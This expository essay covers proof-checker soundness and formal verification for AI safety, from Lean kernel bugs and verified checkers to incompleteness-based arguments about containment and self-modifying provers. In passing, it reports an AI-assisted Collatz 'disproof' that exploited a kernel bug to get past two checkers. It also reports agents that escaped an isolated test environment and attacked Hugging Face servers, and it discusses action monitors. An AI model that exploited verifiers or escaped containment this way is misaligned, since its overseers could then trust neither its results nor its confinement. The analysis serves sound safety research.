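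The form of a theorem also does not show how much logical strength its proof needs. "ZFC is consistent" and Fermat's Last Theorem are both Π₁ statements that Lean can prove, but only the first needs more than ZFC. Carneiro has looked for ways to interpret Lean's universes as smaller sets when a proof does not use their full strength, but has only partial answers so far. Someone has to read a safety proof in Lean to find out whether it could be carried out in elementary arithmetic.

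### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, from which any statement follows.

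In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traces the error to a missing check. When the kernel processed one complicated kind of type definition, it did not type-check part of the definition. The developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but its old version lacked an unrelated check, and the disproof was constructed to get past both programs. Bailey's project had fixed its own fault a week before the Lean report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report.

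Independent checkers protect well against accidents, since two programs rarely make the same mistake on the same proof, but less well against a capable system that searches for a proof both will accept. Checkers also may not be fully independent. Lean4lean, a checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, had the same fault as the official kernel because he had copied the kernel's treatment of these definitions.

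After the Collatz episode, OpenAI lent the Lean developers an AI specialized in cybersecurity, which found several more bugs in the kernel. Nanoda caught all of them. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that bug discoveries also rose briefly in other checkers and proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked to.

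Lean 4 was at more risk of soundness bugs than Lean 3. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. The developers of Lean 4 then added kernel features for speed and convenience, which introduced several bugs. The redesign also made the old external checkers unusable.

By December 2026, the Kernel Arena had 36 checkers. It is a public collection that runs them on common tests, including the Collatz exploit. Lean gained a command that exports a proof as plain data and has several kernels check it in isolation. The developers also began to simplify the logic that a kernel must implement.

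### A kernel with a consistency proof

Using more checkers makes a shared mistake less likely, but proving one checker correct would rule out a whole class of mistakes. Carneiro had been working towards such a proof with lean4lean for years. In the process he found an error in his 2019 thesis's proof that an expression has essentially only one type. His consistency result still holds because the set-theoretic model can be reached without this claim. According to the 2026 version of *Lean4Lean*, the verification has also exposed a soundness bug, which the developers fixed.

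Looking for a faster way, Breitner first had Claude build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simple form of set theory. The checker would have produced a certificate for every proof, similar to the certificates for neural networks, but the extra work made it too slow. He then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a Lean checker that comes with a general proof that it is sound.

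De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) states the theorem that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. False has no proof in such a model, so con-leche never accepts a proof of False. The model follows Carneiro's, which needs ZFC with as many inaccessible cardinals as the proof requires, or ZFC∞ for all proofs together. The theorem assumes that this set theory is consistent.

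Nobody can remove that assumption while keeping the proof in Lean. If Lean proved without it that con-leche never accepts a proof of False, and con-leche can check every proof that Lean's rules allow, then Lean would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, Lean would then be inconsistent.

For any fixed n, Lean can prove that its own rules restricted to n universes are consistent, because higher universes supply the inaccessible cardinals needed for Carneiro's model. A checker that rejected every proof with more than ten universes could therefore have a consistency theorem in Lean that doesn't need the assumption, and it might still accept all of Mathlib. But a user would have to trust Lean's higher universes to believe the theorem, so the assumption would move from the theorem's statement into the logic that proves it.

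The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. That kernel has had bugs, but the proof could be wrong only if it exploited one, and anyone can recheck it with nanoda or another kernel.

The theorem does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, or the software and hardware that run it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug that affects one program is unlikely to affect the other. Con-leche is fast as well as proven sound, and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

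### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function on the complex numbers. It doesn't look like a statement about a program, but Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that it is equivalent to the following claim. For every whole number n ≥ 1,

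σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side about 28.32. If some n violated the inequality, a computer could confirm this by calculating the right side precisely enough. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore equivalent to a Π₁ statement, namely that a program searching for a violation never finds one. As with a safety theorem, a proof in a consistent theory is enough to establish that it is true.

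The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, so nobody could check it by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day using four tests from the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement had to be correct, the code had to compile, the code had to prove exactly that statement, and the proof had to be valid. No kernel can check whether a formal statement captures the intended meaning, so for the first test the communities relied on Mathlib's existing definition, which experts had already examined. For the third, two separate programs compared Mathlib's statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved.

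Sutherland (2026) reports the checkers' results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and takes up about 62 gigabytes when exported as plain data. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche after just over 3 minutes on 64. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 files, though Sutherland had to raise a limit on the number of steps for five of them.

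The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported it. The soundness theorem allows a checker to decline a valid proof.

The two communities wrote that the verified checkers also address the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed. The checkers do so relative to set theory, so anyone who doubts that inaccessible cardinals are consistent can still doubt the result. But that doubt would be about axioms that set theorists have studied for decades rather than the details of Lean's type theory.

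### Should a kernel be this large?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, draws a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that Lean and Rocq build too much into their kernels. In Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light, developers derive recursive functions and data types from a few basic axioms. This is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake cannot cause a contradiction. Lean's kernel includes general rules for data types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Paulson says a number of Rocq's soundness bugs also came from built-in features, particularly pattern matching with recursive functions.

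Paulson also objects to proof objects, the complete records that Lean keeps so that other programs can recheck a proof. HOL Light doesn't need to store them, because its programming language ensures that only the functions implementing the rules of logic can create a theorem. Paulson knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed, and nanoda had missed this one too. For users who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

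De Moura's postmortem appeared two days later and contains an answer to Paulson's claim, although he was responding to a suggestion to restrict what Lean programs can send to the kernel. An attacker could bypass any such restriction by writing files or changing memory directly, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, in a separate process. Proof objects make this possible. Nanoda's record on the bugs that OpenAI's AI found also weakens Paulson's claim, although those were test cases from a deliberate search, not false theorems that someone had relied on. The Riemann proof is a stronger argument for proof objects, because several unrelated programs could check the same exported file without running any of Alpöge's code.

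Paulson has a stronger case about the size of the kernel. He wonders why dependent type theories like Lean's don't derive their data types from something simpler. Breitner's work suggests that they could. While developing con-leche, he built a tool that constructs every kind of Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold. Lean's developers now want simpler kernels as well. HOL Light's weaker logic would easily be enough for most safety proofs, so a new safety project may benefit more from a small verified kernel than from Lean's extra strength. The main drawback is losing Mathlib and the AI tools that already write Lean well.

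In all these cases the errors came from the implementation. The Collatz disproof did not depend on inaccessible cardinals, and the same missing check would have allowed a proof of False in a theory far weaker than ZFC. A stronger logic would not have helped, because a kernel that skips a check can accept proofs that are not valid in any theory. A weaker logic helps only if it leads to a simpler program.

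## Claims that incompleteness rules out safety proofs

ZFC cannot settle the behaviour of some programs, including some very short ones. Several researchers have argued from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that nobody can fully guarantee the safety of advanced AI, but their arguments either prove less than the researchers claim or concern a task that a safety case does not require.

### A machine that searches for a contradiction

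A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a fixed number of states and a tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1. For each state and each symbol it can read, one instruction specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A machine with 215 states therefore has 430 instructions. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists one that halts only if ZFC is inconsistent.

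Some Turing machines halt if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, such a machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this without proving its own consistency. "This machine never halts" is a Π₁ statement, like a safety claim. Unlike the continuum hypothesis, which has no effect on what any program does, the consistency of ZFC determines whether this machine halts. Stronger axioms help here, because Lean proves that ZFC is consistent and can therefore prove that the machine never halts.

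*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) described the first machine of this kind, which had 7,910 states and relied on a result that Harvey Friedman had announced without publishing a proof. Stefan O'Rear's 748-state machine doesn't need that result because it searches directly for a contradiction. *The Undecidability of BB(748)* (Riebel, 2023) explains how O'Rear's machine works and removes three more states. The machine goes through all possible proofs, each written as a list of steps, and keeps a stack of the formulas it has derived.

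- Each step has a code and up to three parameters. Code 1 applies modus ponens (from φ and "if φ, then ψ", derive ψ), code 2 adds "for all", codes 3 to 13 add logical axioms, and higher codes add axioms of set theory.
- If a step breaks a rule, the machine adds the harmless formula "x = x" instead. It never has to reject a proof.
- After each step, the machine checks whether the newest formula is "x ∈ x", and halts if so. This formula would make every set an element of itself, but the empty set has no elements.

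O'Rear's machine does not use the axiom of choice or the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. Ligocki and House explain in an exchange of notes that this makes no difference, because a weak theory such as PRA can prove that a contradiction in ZFC would yield one in the theory without those two axioms. The proof translates each statement into one about a restricted collection of sets, which for the axiom of choice is Gödel's constructible universe.

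Andrew Wade reduced the machine to 432 states in 2025. Four successively smaller machines followed between October 11 and 21, 2026, the last of which was Vladimir Reshetnikov's, with 215 states. Some of the new machines use simpler theories with the same consistency strength as ZFC. theHigherGeometer (2026) remarked on Mastodon that the theory behind Elliot Glazer's 230-state machine seems to have only one axiom scheme. Ligocki had warned that such intricate constructions could contain small bugs, but the last three machines come with proofs in Rocq. ChatGPT helped find two of these machines, and Claude helped formalize all three.

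The smallest machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) gives the lower bound by settling the behaviour of every machine with up to five states. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough. Ordinary open problems can also be encoded in small machines. One with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes.

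### The Laver function

Another short program may need much stronger axioms. It computes a function that Richard Laver defined in 1992:

```
star(m, a, b):
    if a = 2^m: return b
    if b = 1: return a + 1
    return star(m, star(m, a, b − 1), a + 1)

F(n):
    m := 1
    repeat forever:
        k := 1
        repeat n times: k := star(m, 1, k)
        if k ≠ 2^m: return m − 1
        m := m + 1
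```

The function star fills in a table with 2ᵐ rows and columns. For m = 2 the table is:

| a \ b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **2** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **4** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To compute F(n), the program starts with k = 1 and looks up column k of the first row n times, each time replacing k with the entry it finds. It repeats this in larger and larger tables until k no longer ends at the table's largest number. For n = 2, k goes from 1 to 2 to 4 in the table above, where 4 is the largest number. In the next table the first row begins 2, 4, 6, 8, so k again ends at 4. The largest number is now 8, so the program stops and returns F(2) = 2.

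The first values are F(0) = 0, F(1) = 1, F(2) = 2 and F(3) = 4. According to FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026), F(4) is too large for any computer to store. The only known proof that the program halts for every n uses a large cardinal axiom called I3. Roughly, I3 states that some enormous level of the set-theoretic hierarchy can be mapped into itself by a map that moves some sets but preserves every statement about them. I3 is far stronger than ZFC∞, so Lean can use this proof only with I3 as an extra assumption.

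Nobody has shown that proving the program's termination requires an axiom as strong as I3. Renrui Qi proved in 2025 that, if I3 holds, PA is not enough. The proof compares F with a sequence of ever faster-growing functions that starts with f₀(n) = n + 1. Each later function applies the one before it n times, so f₁(n) = 2n and f₂(n) = n·2ⁿ. The sequence continues through the infinite ordinals, and any function that PA can prove total (defined for every input) grows more slowly than the function with index ε₀. Qi showed that F outgrows that function. In 1993 Randall Dougherty had shown only that F grows at least about as fast as the function with index ω + 1.

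Qi's techniques come from googology, the recreational study of large numbers, and few people know both that field and set theory well enough to referee his 42-page paper. A team at Peking University therefore used AI agents to formalize the proof in Lean, repairing parts of it, and announced the result in September 2026.

As with the Hydra game, PA's limitation applies only to the general claim. Elementary arithmetic (EA) can prove each true case, though nobody could write down the proof for n = 4. The general claim is a Π₂ statement, so trusting its proof requires more than believing that I3 is consistent.

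### Whether anyone would deploy such a program

Both programs search with no time limit, and we need strong axioms to prove whether the search ends. A deadline removes that need. "The machine does not halt within a trillion steps" is a finite claim that can be proved or refuted in EA, and a version of the Laver program that gives up after a trillion steps obviously halts. An engineer would want a deadline anyway, because a program that may take longer than the age of the universe to answer is useless even if it provably halts.

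Proof checkers are an exception, since people do use them. The claim that a checker such as con-leche never accepts a proof of False depends on the consistency of the checker's logic.

Unprovable behaviour might also arise by accident. If Aaronson's conjecture is right, some programs that ZFC cannot settle are tiny, and a large piece of software might contain something similar without anyone noticing. A simple check on the program's actions can remove this problem for safety claims, as the valve example below shows.

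### Complexity and the safety of single outputs

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no verifier can certify all safe behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity close to a million bits.

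Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x containing an input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy on that input. The theorem concerns any theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

To see why, suppose T did prove such a statement. A short program could then search T's proofs until it found a statement of this kind, and print the x in it. If the program, including the number n, takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, then x has a complexity of at most 10,000 bits, although T has proved that its complexity is above 20,000.

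This is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem with P(x) added. The argument doesn't depend on what P(x) means, because it shows only that T cannot prove that x is complex. Hasan nevertheless concludes that T cannot certify every compliant x above a given complexity, which would require showing that T sometimes fails to prove P(x) itself.

The valve controller provides a counterexample. Suppose the input is a record of a million random button readings, the output is a valve opening of 40 percent, and the policy forbids anything above 100. The string x has a complexity of about a million bits, but proving that it complies only requires checking that 40 is at most 100. The example can also satisfy Hasan's assumption that a fixed fraction of all strings of suitable lengths comply. If the output is any 7-bit number, 101 of its 128 possible values are allowed.

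The same is true whenever a computer can check a single output against the policy. If x complies, the check is a finite computation that even Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory, can reproduce. Robinson arithmetic therefore proves every true statement P(x), however complex x is.

Hasan's conclusion does hold for some policies that no computer can check, such as "the output is a program that never halts". No program can list exactly the true cases, so infinitely many of them are unprovable in T. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below a given bound, so some of the unprovable cases are above it. But the conclusion then follows from Turing's theorem and has nothing to do with the complexity of x.

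Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This is good advice, and it resembles the certificates for neural networks. But it would not get around the limit he describes, because if T could not prove P(x), there would be no proof in T to attach.

### Containment and the halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that containment is undecidable. Such arguments work like Kang and Kim's proof that no procedure can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe.

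The theorem is correct, but containment does not require a procedure that classifies every program. A gatekeeper can admit only programs that come with a safety proof in some fixed theory. If the theory is consistent, the gatekeeper never admits an unsafe program. By Turing's theorem, it also rejects infinitely many safe programs, whatever theory it uses. With a stronger theory, it would admit more of them.

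Even a program whose safety nobody can prove may be usable with a small change. Suppose someone adds a search for contradictions in ZFC to the valve controller, and programs it to open the valve to 200 percent if the search succeeds. If ZFC is consistent, the controller is safe but ZFC cannot prove it. Now add a check just before each new setting reaches the valve:

```
if setting > 100 then setting := 100
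```

EA proves that the new controller is safe, because no setting above 100 can reach the valve. If the old controller was safe, the new one behaves identically, because the check never changes anything.

In general, one can add a monitor that checks each action and blocks any that would violate the specification. This works if a computer can recognize a forbidden action before it takes effect and blocking the action is safe. An aircraft cannot always stop and wait, so its monitor would need a safe manoeuvre to fall back on. A monitor also cannot guarantee that a program eventually answers, because no single action violates that requirement.

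Kang and Kim point out that a monitor also has to cover every escape route. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. The agents got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents combined several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. The builders could in principle have found and closed this route, so the failure does not illustrate undecidability.

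### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, make a more careful argument. They consider a system that may answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people *trusts* it if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

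They prove that no system can have all three. One of the tasks is to determine whether a program halts on every input. For any system A, they construct a program that takes another program P and a record t as input. In outline it does this:

```
G(P, t):
    if t is a valid record of A concluding that P always halts:
        run P on (P, t) and return a different result
    otherwise return 0
```

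If A is accurate, G always halts, because checking the record takes finitely many steps and G runs P only if A has concluded that P always halts.

But an accurate A can never classify G as always halting. If it did, let t be the record of that run of A. On the input (G, t), G would run itself on the same input and return a different result. If G halted, its result would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. So G would never halt on (G, t), and A would be wrong.

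A person who trusts A can therefore conclude that G always halts, while A has to abstain. This difference comes entirely from the definition of trust. Without trust, the person can prove only that if A is accurate, G always halts, and a capable system could prove this too. A cannot give this as its answer because the task allows only "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" and "don't know".

To drop the "if", the person assumes that A is accurate, and the definition allows this assumption to rest on tests or even on a mistake. Calling the result "provably correct" therefore overstates it, because the proof has an unproved premise. The person is using a reflection principle for A, and by Löb's theorem a consistent theory cannot prove its own reflection principle. A machine that trusts A could draw the same conclusion. Conversely, if a program could simulate Alice's reasoning, the same construction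 would produce a question that Alice could not answer correctly but a machine that trusts her could.

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorem shows no machine can match human mathematicians, and they do not claim that humans reason better than machines in general. They accept that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. Training a new version of A to recognize G would not remove the limit, because one can build another program like G from the new version.

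A deadline does not entirely remove the limit either. For example, a program could run A to predict whether the program will run for more than a trillion steps, and halt as soon as A outputs "yes". If A is accurate, it must abstain unless it takes almost a trillion steps to answer, because a quick "yes" would make the program halt early. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program will not halt within a trillion steps. EA can prove this without that assumption by tracing the program for a trillion steps, so the assumption only shortens the proof.

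Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to safety. Suppose that a program A always halts, never does anything harmful, and checks whether other programs are harmless. If A is accurate and trusted, there is a program that a person can prove harmless but A cannot. This is a minor drawback in a safety checker, because abstaining on a program built to confuse it causes no harm, and the theorem still allows the checker to be both accurate and trusted, which are the properties a safety case relies on.

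### Designing systems for proof

In reply to the halting problem, Steve Omohundro argues that engineers can design their systems to be verifiable, so they do not have to verify arbitrary software. Verified compilers and operating system kernels show that this can work. The designers of such a system know why it should be safe and can write the code so that the invariant is easy to state. They can also leave out unbounded searches or give them a time limit.

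The reply covers systems designed with a proof in mind, but not a trained network taken as it is. Nobody designs a language model's weights around an invariant, and training does not produce one that people can read off. Even so, incompleteness is not the main obstacle. As with ACAS Xu, a network with finite precision and a limited input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so EA can prove every true claim about its outputs, but the proofs quickly become too long. However, if an agent runs the network in a loop with unlimited memory, any given theory may be unable to prove some true claims about the agent.

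Omohundro suggests having untrusted AI systems produce code or designs together with proofs, which a trusted checker then verifies. This avoids having to prove anything about the AI systems themselves, but it works only where someone can formally define a safe result. It is easy to specify that a program must never open a valve beyond 100 percent, but proving that a program's ordinary-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server would require an accurate formal model of that server, including the bug.

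## Programs that rewrite themselves under proof

Most safety proofs concern programs whose code stays the same, but some programs change their own code as they run. A just-in-time compiler writes new machine code and jumps to it, and a hot patcher repairs a program without stopping it. Proving such programs safe takes extra work but no stronger axioms, as long as the theory used to judge each change stays fixed. The theorem prover Milawa has replaced its own proof checker ten times under a fixed theory.

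### Code as part of the state

This valve controller rewrites its first line:

```
1  valve := 0
2  read n
3  if n ≤ 100 then replace line 1 with "valve := n"
4  go to line 1
```

The valve starts at 0, n is a whole number, and the specification again forbids any opening above 100 percent. The invariant now has to describe the code as well as the valve: valve is at most 100, line 1 has the form "valve := k" for some k up to 100, and lines 2 to 4 are as printed.

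- Line 1 sets valve to k, which is at most 100.
- Line 2 changes only n.
- Line 3 changes line 1 only if n is at most 100, so the new line has the required form.
- Line 4 changes nothing.

The program can take 101 forms, and the proof does not list them. An ordinary safety proof also relies on the code staying as printed, but leaves that assumption unstated. Safety is still a Π₁ statement, because a computer can simulate the rewritten lines too. Elementary arithmetic (EA) proves this statement.

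*Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) developed this idea into a program logic, a set of rules for proving claims about a program piece by piece. Earlier logics assumed that the code in memory never changes, but this one treats code like any other data, and its rules are proved sound in Coq (now Rocq). *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an analyser that extracts memory safety properties automatically and handles several of the 2007 paper's test programs. The analyser is also proved correct in Coq. Work on realistic software is still at an early stage. *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code*, presented in June 2026, supports programs that change parts of single instructions, but it gives a detailed proof only for a toy program and sketches one for a hot patcher.

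Processors keep copies of recent instructions in a cache, so the valve controller might go on executing an old line 1 after line 3 has replaced it. The valve would still be safe, since every earlier version of line 1 had the required form, but the controller would not use the latest n. Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010) therefore includes the instruction cache in its model of the processor. For a just-in-time compiler, the invariant is that each piece of generated code does the same as the source it came from. A single theorem about the code generator, proved in advance for all source programs, keeps this true however much code it later generates. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie, 2023) takes most of that theorem from CompCert, a verified compiler for C.

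A program could also check its own rewrites and install only code that comes with a safety proof in a fixed theory T. If T is consistent, any number of these rewrites are safe. T cannot prove that this arrangement is safe, because it would have to prove that T has no proof that some obviously unsafe program is safe, and this would prove T's own consistency. Milawa avoids this difficulty by proving a weaker property of each change.

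### Milawa's eleven levels

Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for his 2009 doctorate at the University of Texas. Its logic resembles that of ACL2, including induction up to ε₀. Milawa starts with a proof checker of about 800 lines, called Level 1, which accepts only proofs written out in the most basic steps. Because such proofs become enormous, the kernel has a "switch" command that replaces the current checker with one the user has defined.

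Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain what the kernel requires first. The user must prove a "fidelity claim", using the checker currently installed. In outline it reads:

for every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then there is a p that Level 1 accepts as a proof of φ.

One rule that Level 2 adds is to infer "B or A" from "A or B". Level 1 has no such rule, but it can reach the same conclusion in a few steps:

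1. A or B. (Given.)
2. Not-A or A. (Level 1 allows this for every formula A.)
3. B or A. (From "A or B" and "not-A or C", Level 1 can infer "B or C". Here C is A.)

Davis wrote a function that takes any Level 1 proof of "A or B" and adds these steps. He then proved that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof of "B or A". Level 2 can therefore accept the swap as a single step. As Moore emphasizes in *Milawa*, nobody has to generate the long proof, because Davis has shown that it exists.

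Level 2 has 26 new rules of this kind. Its fidelity claim needed a full Level 1 proof, since no better checker was available yet. Including the groundwork, that took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes. Davis could then prove the fidelity of Level 3 in the shorter Level 2 style, and so on. Later levels add rules for equality, splitting into cases and rewriting terms, and Level 11 accepts whole sequences of high-level proof commands. The entire process takes 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes. *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011) reports that, by the end, an 800-line checker has approved a prover of about 100,000 lines.

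Davis and Myreen measured the benefit on one moderately difficult theorem, the claim that Milawa's function for evaluating expressions is faithful to the logic. Sizes are in pairs, the basic unit of Lisp data.

| Checker | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Construction failed after using 25 gigabytes | – |
| Level 2 | 8,289 million pairs | 8.7 hours |
| Level 7 | 222 million pairs | 31 minutes |
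| Level 11 | 27 million pairs | 2.7 minutes |

A fidelity claim is about a function defined in the logic, but the kernel runs a compiled program. If the two differed, the proof would not apply to the checker that actually runs. Milawa's kernel therefore creates both from the same definition and prevents the function from being redefined afterwards.

### Why Gödel's theorem does not prevent the switch

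It may look as if Milawa proves its own soundness, which Gödel's second theorem would forbid. But the fidelity claim is different from a reflection principle:

- Fidelity: if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then T proves φ.
- Reflection: if T proves φ, then φ.

Fidelity compares two programs that manipulate formulas and does not depend on whether φ is true. If the new checker is an exact copy of Level 1, the fidelity claim is trivial, because p can be x itself. Yet by Löb's theorem, Milawa's logic cannot prove in general that what Level 1 accepts is true.

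The switch requires trusting slightly more than the consistency of T, because the fidelity claim is a Π₂ statement ("for every x there is a p") and a consistent theory can prove false Π₂ statements. For example, a kernel that used ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" could prove that every formula has a proof. It would then approve a checker that accepts anything, including 0 = 1, as a theorem.

The remedy is to require an explicit function, build, with a known bound on its running time. "For every x that the new checker accepts, build(x) is a Level 1 proof of the same formula" is a Π₁ statement, so if T proves it and is consistent, it is true. Milawa's kernel requires only that a proof exist, but Davis established the claims by writing functions that construct one.

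### Verifying Milawa down to machine code

Davis's dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, left the soundness of Level 1 and the consistency of its logic to human scrutiny. Davis and Myreen later proved both in the proof assistant HOL4. They also proved that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp implement the logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system built for the purpose, runs the kernel correctly on x86 processors. Their final theorem is that any statement Milawa reports as proved, when running on Jitawa, is true.

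Jitawa needs its own verified just-in-time compiler because the kernel has to compile each new checker before using it. Jitawa consists of 8,200 machine instructions, plus about 400 unverified lines of C and assembly that set up memory. Running through all eleven levels takes five days, about eight times as long as on a conventional Lisp system.

The final theorem is that Milawa's theorems are true. Gödel's limit does apply here, so Milawa's own logic could not have proved the theorem. Milawa's induction rule is sound only if the ordinals below ε₀ are well-ordered. HOL4 easily proves this in simple type theory, which HOL Light also uses.

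### A compiler that compiles itself, and a prover that runs new code

CakeML is a programming language with a compiler verified in HOL4. The compiler is written in CakeML, so its correctness theorem applies to its own source code. Compiling the compiler therefore produces machine code with a proof of correctness.

*Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) made this compiler available to running programs. A new operation, Eval, compiles source code, places the result in memory directly after the existing code, and runs it. Old and new functions can call each other. The invariant is that before and after every Eval, memory holds a complete, valid program, as if the compiler had translated all of it at once.

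This was hard to prove because the compiler translates a program in more than 30 passes through eight intermediate languages, and the proof has to define what "run these bytes" means in each of them. Sewell and colleagues added an oracle, used only in the proof, that supplies the program each block of bytes came from. The definition checks that this program compiles to exactly those bytes, then gives the bytes that program's meaning. Such an oracle exists because a CakeML program's inputs determine its behaviour, including everything it will ever pass to Eval.

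Eval was made mainly for Candle, the verified version of HOL Light. Candle's users write their own proof procedures, which Candle compiles and runs immediately. Unlike Milawa, Candle does not require a proof about this new code, because, as in HOL Light, only kernel functions can create a theorem. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) present a theorem that covers the machine code: every fact that Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic.

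CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that "exports" in the theorem refers to output on a special channel controlled by the kernel. User code can still print "0 = 1 is a theorem" as ordinary text, and by default both kinds of output go to the same place. CakeML's model of memory also leaves out caches and permissions, so the code that makes newly written instructions safe to execute is unverified, and users have to trust it.

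### What Candle's soundness theorem assumes

HOL4 can prove outright that Candle follows the rules of higher-order logic, but it cannot prove that those rules lead only to valid statements, because HOL4 uses essentially the same logic. Candle's soundness theorem therefore includes the explicit assumption that a large enough universe of sets exists.

In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) used Isabelle/HOL to determine how much logical strength is needed to prove a close relative of this logic consistent. Without an axiom of infinity, the logic has a model with one individual and two truth values, in which every type is finite. Isabelle/HOL can prove this version consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not rule that out because the version is too weak to express arithmetic. With the axiom of infinity, they had to add a universe of sets, but the types use only a small part of it, and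 ZFC proves that this part exists. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes an earlier verification of HOL Light as using "a large cardinal", which suggests far more strength than this logic requires. The soundness proof for the Lean checker con-leche, by contrast, does need inaccessible cardinals.

Recent work has mostly made these systems faster and applied them more widely. Higher-order logic has no basic rule for computation, so proving that 5, 9 and 1 add to 15 takes many small steps. In *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* (2023), Abrahamsson and Myreen added a computing function to Candle's kernel and proved it sound with respect to the existing rules, much as Davis did for Milawa's new checkers. The function made some proofs several orders of magnitude faster. Their 2025 follow-up, *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, brought it to HOL4, where evaluating part of the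 CakeML compiler became about ten times faster.

CakeML's *Publications* also lists a 2025 certificate checker for binarized neural networks and a 2026 verified Scheme compiler. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) presents a compiler for Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. CakeML now lists Candle among its "less active projects".

### Faster proofs, but no new theorems

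With enough time and memory, Milawa's Level 1 could accept a proof of every theorem that Level 11 accepts, because the fidelity claims guarantee that the extensions are conservative. The higher levels can still make an otherwise infeasible proof feasible by shortening it, as the failed Level 1 attempt shows. Unlike the shortening from new axioms, this shortening has a computable limit, because an explicit procedure can expand any Level 11 proof into a Level 1 proof.

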